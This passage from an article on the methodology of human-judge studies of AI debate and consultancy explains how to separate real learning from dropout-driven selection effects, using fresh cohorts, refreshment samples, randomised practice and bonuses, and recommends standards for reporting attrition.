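People who use chatbots often may be younger, better educated or more interested in the task. They are also a selected group, because people who found chatbots confusing have often stopped using them. Comparing heavy users with beginners can therefore produce the same false improvement as a study that loses its weakest judges, even though everyone attended only one session. Everyday chatbot use, such as asking for recipes, also gives people little practice at detecting lies.

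Experience in a related skill has similar problems. All 12 undergraduates in the New York study had competed in debate for at least a year. If they judged better than other people, debating might have trained them, or the debate team might attract and keep people who were already good at weighing arguments.

### Learning that accuracy misses

Judges can also improve without getting more answers right. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time and always claims to be 95% sure. The judge's average score before the penalty is about −0.75. If feedback teaches the judge to claim 84% instead, the average rises to about −0.63, although accuracy hasn't changed. Judges in this study were consistently overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90%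 sure, so better calibration could have raised their scores.

An improvement of this kind among the contractors would partly reflect teaching. Khan and colleagues at first showed trainees a score meant to reward honest probabilities, but many trainees thought the best strategy was always to sound as confident as possible. The researchers removed the score and had the judges complete one to two hours of calibration exercises before the pilots. A learning curve that began in the training week would include the effect of those exercises, which an organisation could give its own staff in an afternoon.

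Some of what judges learn also applies to only one version of a protocol. In a third of the debates that judges at New York University got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, before the other debater could respond. Those judges could have become more accurate just by learning to wait. The contractors could not improve this way, because their debates always ran for three rounds.

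## Study designs that separate learning from selection

Every correction for dropout depends on an assumption about the judges who left. Researchers planning a study can avoid some of these assumptions by controlling which questions judges see, recruiting new judges partway through, or randomising how much practice each judge gets.

### Two meanings of "within-subject"

Researchers often call an oversight study within-subject when every judge sees every condition, such as both debates and consultancies. This makes the comparison between protocols fair, because the same people judge both, but it doesn't show whether judges learned. Suppose strong judges are right 85% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy, weak judges are right 65% and 55% of the time, and nobody learns. With 50 judges of each kind, debate averages 75% and consultancy 65%. If half the weak judges quit after session 1,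 the averages rise to 78.3% and 68.3%. The 10-point gap between protocols is still correct, but accuracy falsely appears to improve under both.

The term can also mean comparing each judge's later sessions with their own earlier ones. Measuring learning requires this comparison, and it works only if the sessions are equally hard. The simplest way to make them so is to prepare all the questions and transcripts before the study, with one version of the AI debaters, and give each judge the questions in a different random order. A hard question then comes up in session 1 for some judges and in session 5 for others. If several questions are about the same story, each judge should get only one of them, or later sessions will be easier for anyone who remembers the plot.

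Changing the protocol between sessions can also look like learning. Suppose judges score 10 points higher in debate than in consultancy. A judge who does only consultancy in session 1 and only debate in session 2 will seem to gain 10 points without learning anything. Reversing the order for half the judges cancels this error only if equal numbers from each half return. If 100 judges start with each protocol, and 90 of those who started with consultancy return but only 60 of those who started with debate, the returning judges will show a false average gain of 2 points. A researcher can avoid this by putting equal numbers of debates and consultancies in every session, so that a judge who quits after any session has done the same amount of both.

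### Veterans and newcomers

Researchers can't always fix the questions and debaters in advance, especially in a project that keeps improving its AI systems. They can instead use a *fresh-cohort* design, recruiting new judges partway through to judge the same questions in the same wave as judges who have been in the study since the start. Anything that makes the wave easier or harder should affect both groups.

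Suppose the veterans score 80% and the newcomers 70%. Some of this gap may be learning, but the veterans are also the people who chose to stay. Their first-session scores help to separate the two effects. In that session, everyone who joined with the veterans averaged 70%, while those who went on to become veterans averaged 75%. Selection therefore accounts for 5 points of the gap and learning for the other 5.

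In general,

$$\text{learning} = (V_{\text{now}} - N_{\text{now}}) - (V_{\text{first}} - C_{\text{first}})$$

where $V$ is the veterans' mean accuracy, $N$ is the newcomers', and $C$ is the mean of the whole entry cohort. The same formula can be written as the veterans' own change minus the difference between the two intakes' first sessions:

$$\text{learning} = (V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{first}}) - (N_{\text{now}} - C_{\text{first}})$$

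If the questions in the later wave had been 4 points easier, the veterans would have scored 84% and the newcomers 74%. The veterans' scores would have risen by 9 points, but the newcomers would also have scored 4 points above the original cohort, so the estimate would still be 9 − 4 = 5 points.

This estimate applies to the judges who stayed, and it is accurate only if the two intakes are equally good. If the newcomers were 3 points weaker than the original recruits, they would score 67% and the estimate of learning would rise to 8 points. Using the same platform, pay and entry test for both intakes makes such a difference less likely. A safer design is to recruit everyone at the start and choose at random who begins immediately and who waits, although some of those waiting will lose interest.

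The calculation also requires the veterans' early advantage to be real skill. If they stayed because of a lucky first score, it subtracts too much. In the earlier example, where all judges are equally accurate and only those with at least seven right out of ten return, the formula would give the same false 8.6-point decline as judge fixed effects. If, say, only 2 of the veterans' 5 points are luck, selection accounts for 3 points of the gap and learning for 7.

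A researcher can reduce this error by setting aside a random half of the first-session questions, hiding those results from judges and managers, and using only that half to estimate the veterans' early advantage. Lucky guesses on the other half can still affect who stays, but they no longer affect the estimate. An unusually good day would raise scores on both halves, so a baseline test on a different day is better if the budget allows it.

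Newcomers also make the estimate less precise. Suppose 50 of 100 original judges remain, 50 newcomers join, each session has 24 questions, and true skill has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The fresh-cohort estimate then has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with about 1.7 for the veterans' own change. Newcomers are mainly a check if random question order has made the sessions equally hard. But if the questions or debaters change between waves, the veterans' own change may be a wrong estimate of learning, and its extra precision is little help.

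### Studies that recruited newcomers

Researchers on ageing have long used newcomers to measure practice effects, because practice can hide mental decline. *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing* (Elman, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) followed American men who had served in the military during the Vietnam era. The men took cognitive tests in up to four waves, about six years apart. The study began with 1,291 men and added 193 newcomers of the same age in the second wave and 124 in the third.

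In the second wave, men who had taken the tests before did better than comparable newcomers on 12 of 30 measures, by 0.14 to 0.34 standard deviations. This comparison can detect a benefit from practice even when everyone's scores are falling, which a simple before-and-after comparison can't. The newcomers had scored lower on a military aptitude test at about age 20, probably by chance. Elman and colleagues adjusted for this, since the difference would otherwise have been mistaken for a benefit from practice. Other differences between long-term participants and newcomers, such as health, could still have affected the results.

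The researchers concluded that newcomers making up about 10% of the sample were enough. That is encouraging for large studies like theirs, where 10% meant more than a hundred people in each of two waves. But in a pool of 21 judges, 10% would be two people, whose average would be far too noisy to use.

A researcher who recruited no newcomers has fewer options. One is the "pseudo-replacement" method in *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates*, which repeatedly selects a quarter of the returning participants and matches them with other people from the first wave who were as old at their first test as the returning participants were at their second. This suits research on ageing, where people reach the same age in different years. It would help much less in an oversight study, because the matched people's scores all come from the first wave and can't show whether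 later questions were easier.

The closest example to AI oversight is a study of how well crowdworkers judge political statements about COVID-19, described in *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023). The researchers recruited 100 newcomers a month from May to August 2020 and used the same 60 statements throughout. They also invited earlier workers back. Returning workers mostly did as well as newcomers or better, which Soprano attributes to learning from experience.

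Selection could explain the same result. Only 29 of the 100 workers from May returned in June, and they may have been better from the start. Comparing their May scores with those of all 100 workers would provide the missing estimate of that initial difference. The researchers also didn't control which statements a returning worker got, because the platform assigned them, according to *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021).

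The newcomers also seem to have got worse. Their average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in May to 140 in August. When Soprano inspected the most frequently misjudged statements, the number of answers that looked like random clicking or irrelevant text rose from 27 in the first month to 166 in the last. A worker from May who had learned nothing could therefore have looked better than the August newcomers. Returning workers in August averaged 213 seconds per statement, longer than the newcomers. Since workers usually sped up during a task, the extra time suggests that those who returned were already more careful, although experience may have taught them to check more.

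### Refreshment samples

A *refreshment sample* is a new random sample that survey researchers draw in a later wave. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2001) shows what researchers can learn about dropout from such a sample. In a two-wave survey, all the original participants answer in the first wave, but only those who stay answer in the second. The refreshment sample adds the distribution of second-wave answers in the whole population, including the kinds of people who left. Researchers can use it to test whether answers are missing at random, which they can't do with the original participants alone.

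Hirano and colleagues also showed that a refreshment sample makes it possible to estimate some forms of informative dropout without assuming a particular distribution of answers. The chance of staying can depend on both answers, provided that their effects add up:

$$P(\text{stay}\mid Y_1, Y_2) = g\big(k_0 + k_1(Y_1) + k_2(Y_2)\big)$$

Here $g$ is a known function, such as the logistic, while $k_1$ and $k_2$ can have almost any shape. If $k_2$ is zero, the second answers are missing at random. The formula assumes that the two answers don't interact, so it can't describe, for example, a low second score that discourages only people who did well the first time. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) shows that the results can be inaccurate when this assumption is wrong.

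Hirano and colleagues assume that taking part once doesn't change a person's later answers, but studies of judge learning aim to measure that change. Newcomers show how the original recruits would have scored in the later wave without practice, but not how the judges who left would have scored with it.

*Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) examines what researchers can learn when people drop out and participation also changes their answers. Without assumptions about who leaves, a single refreshment sample gives only a range for the effect of participation. In the fresh-cohort example, half the original judges stayed. Apart from sampling error, their average without practice would have been between the averages of the worst-scoring and best-scoring halves of the newcomers. If the newcomers' scores are normally distributed around 70% with a standard deviation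 of 13.5 points, those averages are about 59% and 81%. The judges who stayed scored 80%, so practice could have changed their accuracy by anything from −1 to +21 points.

The range would be less than half as wide if 80% of the judges had stayed. But Okubo proves that collecting more sessions from the same judges doesn't narrow it unless the researcher assumes some connection between who is selected in different waves. The estimate of 5 points relies on such an assumption, that the veterans' advantage in their first session carried over to the later one.

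Many survey researchers instead compare veterans only with newcomers who also come back, which Okubo calls *survival matching*. In an oversight study, this could easily remove too little selection, because a veteran in session 5 has had four chances to quit, while a newcomer who has returned once has had only one. If newcomers who returned once had averaged 72% in their first session, the estimate of learning would be 8 points instead of 5. The researcher could wait until the newcomers have also reached session 5, but the comparison then works only if both intakes lose the same kinds of people. If survival matching and the first-session calculation give different answers, at least one of their assumptions is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

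The timing of recruitment also matters. Suppose new judges start in waves 1, 3 and 5 and never miss a session. The judges present in wave 3 are in their first or third session, and those in wave 4 are in their second or fourth. No wave includes both first and second sessions, so a gain between them could be due to easier questions in the later wave. Okubo shows more generally that recruiting at a regular interval of more than one wave makes it impossible to tell how quickly the effect of participation levels off. An extra intake in wave 2 can solve this problem if the study follows those judges for long enough.

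### Randomising the amount of practice

A more direct design assigns judges at random to different amounts of practice, then gives everyone the same test in the same week. One group might take the test with no practice and another after eight sessions. If everyone takes the test, the difference between the groups' average scores is the effect of practice on all recruits. The researcher doesn't need to compare anyone's scores over time, so changes in question difficulty before the test don't matter.

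People assigned to eight sessions have more opportunities to leave before the test than people assigned no practice. Suppose each group starts with 100 people, practice would raise average accuracy across all 100 from 70% to 74%, and people who miss the test would have averaged 10 points less than those who take it. If 5 people miss it in the group without practice and 30 in the group with practice, those who take it average 70.5% and 77%, so practice appears to add 6.5 points instead of 4.

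Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report losses of this kind in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a study of personal advice. They assigned 1,400 American adults to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different AI system in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a control group only answered surveys at the beginning and end. In the AI groups, 84.3% of participants completed every session, while 90% of the control group completed both surveys.

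Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout across conditions (p = 0.36), but their test statistic matches a comparison of only the three AI groups. If all four groups were about the same size, dropout in the AI groups differed from dropout in the control group by nearly three standard errors. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, since someone who missed one conversation could still have answered the final survey. Even so, random assignment clearly didn't guarantee equal retention.

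The best remedy for dropout is to invite everyone to the test, including people who quit practicing, and to pay them separately for taking it. The researcher should then compare people by assigned group, regardless of how much practice they completed. This measures the effect of *offering* practice. If 30 of the 100 people in the long-practice group quit early and gained 1 point each, while the other 70 gained 4, the average effect of the offer is 3.1 points.

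Giving the short group other paid work, such as proofreading, would make the groups' time commitments more equal. People who dislike proofreading may differ from those who dislike judging, though, so equal dropout rates wouldn't guarantee comparable groups. If dropout rates still differ, trimming bounds can show how much the difference might affect the estimate of learning.

### Retention and completion bonuses

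Recent studies show that crowdworkers will come back for many sessions under good conditions. The table shows how much each level of retention would raise a pooled accuracy curve if the people who left were 10 points less accurate than those who stayed.

| Study | Schedule | Share who stayed | False rise with a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | Five daily sessions | 90.2% (999 of 1,107) | 1.0 point |
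| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 sessions over three weeks | 84.3% | 1.6 points |
| Soprano | A second task one month later | 29% (29 of 100) | 7.1 points |

The first two studies involved conversations about personal matters, which people may enjoy more than reading three rounds of argument about a story. Both research teams also worked hard to keep participants. In *Tailored to you*, participants earned $20 an hour, had 22 hours to complete each session and received three reminders. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers contacted earlier workers by sending a one-cent bonus with an invitation.

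Participants in *Tailored to you* who finished all five sessions received an extra $4, which added roughly 9% to the pay for five sessions of average length. The researchers presented it as a reward for performance on a task in the last session but paid everyone the full amount. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions and spread it over the three weeks. Neither team randomised its bonus, so the high retention isn't evidence that bonuses work. The hourly pay, the reminders or the choice of participants could have mattered more.

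It is also unclear whether bonuses change which judges stay. A bonus could reduce the composition effect by keeping weaker judges, but it might also keep bored judges who rush through the remaining sessions for the money. Their falling accuracy would lower the learning curve even with almost no dropout.

A researcher could find out by randomising the bonus. Suppose 70 of 100 judges finish when the bonus is $5 and gain an average of 4 points, while 90 of 100 finish when it is $25 and gain an average of 3.5. If everyone who would finish for $5 would also finish for $25, the larger bonus kept 20 additional judges, and they must have gained an average of 1.75 points:

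$$\frac{90 \times 3.5 - 70 \times 4}{20} = 1.75$$

A study can randomly offer judges a larger or smaller bonus for attending sessions. If the larger bonus kept more judges in the study, but those who stayed improved less on average than those who stayed for the smaller one, this would be good evidence that judges who are close to quitting learn more slowly, provided the larger bonus didn't change how hard people worked. A random bonus is also a good candidate for the variable that Heckman's selection model needs, since it should affect whether judges stay without directly affecting their accuracy. For the same reason, the bonus should depend on attendance and not on correct answers.

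Paying in instalments may help too. A large payment at the end gives someone in session 4 a strong reason to continue, but it may do little to keep someone who is thinking of quitting after session 1. Soprano, who surveyed crowdworkers about studies with repeated sessions, recommends partial payments and suggests considering bonuses.

### Procedures for crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can leave without giving a reason, so researchers should give everyone a baseline test before session 1, with questions like those in the study. Researchers shouldn't show workers their scores or use them to decide who continues. The scores then measure every judge's starting skill, including those who later leave, and have no direct effect on who stays.

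Researchers should invite every judge to every later session, even after the judge misses one. *Tailored to you* excluded anyone who failed to finish a session before it closed. That rule is reasonable in a study of five consecutive days, but it permanently removes a judge who was busy for one evening. In a longer study, a judge who misses session 3 can do it a week later. The researchers should record the delay, since a long break may reduce the judge's skill.

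Researchers should also offer a paid exit test to judges who stop attending, preferably at a higher hourly rate than an ordinary session. The test can use unseen questions from the same random pool. It provides a later score for judges who attended only session 1, whom a fixed-effects analysis would otherwise leave out. It also shows whether leavers had improved as much as stayers with the same amount of practice, but not how much they would have gained from further sessions.

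Some leavers will also ignore the invitation to the exit test, and the results for the rest will be noisy. If 24 leavers each answer 24 questions in session 1 and another 24 in the exit test, the standard error of their average change will be about 2.7 points. With that much error, the test could not distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 3, but it would reveal a large difference in learning.

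### Procedures for contractors

When judges are contractors, a researcher can often learn exactly why one left if the vendor keeps records. Before the study starts, the researcher and vendor should agree on the rules for removing judges. For each removal, the vendor should log the date, the rule and the score that triggered it. The vendor should also log any exceptions a manager makes, because an analysis that assumes the written rules were followed would otherwise be wrong.

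Researchers should not remove judges based on their scores in the study, because luck in those scores would then affect who stays. If they have to monitor quality, they can use separate questions, preferably on a different day, and leave them out of the learning curve. Judge fixed effects can then correct for the removal of weaker judges. Researchers also shouldn't show judges a running score next to a strict pass mark, since workers who saw both left sooner in the experiment by Hata and colleagues.

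The project could also keep a random fifth of the judges who fail the quality check and count each of them as five people in a weighted analysis. This avoids the problem of a strict cut-off. Judges who cheat would still be excluded, because their answers provide no information about how people learn.

Researchers should record promotions in the same detail as removals, including when each judge moved, who made the decision and whether performance was a reason. Start dates also matter, particularly in a study like the one at New York University, where different people joined in spring and summer.

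### The minimum report

Readers can't check for selection if a paper contains only average accuracy and the number of judges who finished. At a minimum, researchers should report how many judges were present at each session, and show the pooled curve next to the change within judges. For the earlier hypothetical study in which nobody learned and mostly weak judges left, the table would be:

| Session | Judges present | Pooled accuracy | The same judges' accuracy in session 1 | Average change since session 1 |
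|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70.0% | 70.0% | – |
| 2 | 60 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 0 |

Readers also need to know why judges left, because the within-judge change is misleading if staying depended on a lucky score. A second table should group judges by their last session and give their first-session accuracy and reasons for leaving. The reasons in this example are invented.

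| Last session attended | Judges | Accuracy in session 1 | Reasons for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65.0% | 25 quit, 5 removed, 10 unknown |
| 2 | 20 | 68.0% | 9 quit, 8 reassigned, 3 unknown |
| 3 (finished) | 40 | 76.0% | – |

Judges whose status is unknown should have a separate category, because counting them as having quit would hide how little the researcher knows about them. The report should also state when the count begins. In the first month of the COVID-19 study, 334 workers accepted the task, 188 abandoned it, 46 failed the quality checks and 100 finished. A table that started with those 100 would describe later losses accurately but leave out most of the people who tried the task.

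In a study with about 20 judges, the average for each exit group may cover only two or three people. The researcher could instead publish every judge's score in every session, with names removed, which would take less than a page.
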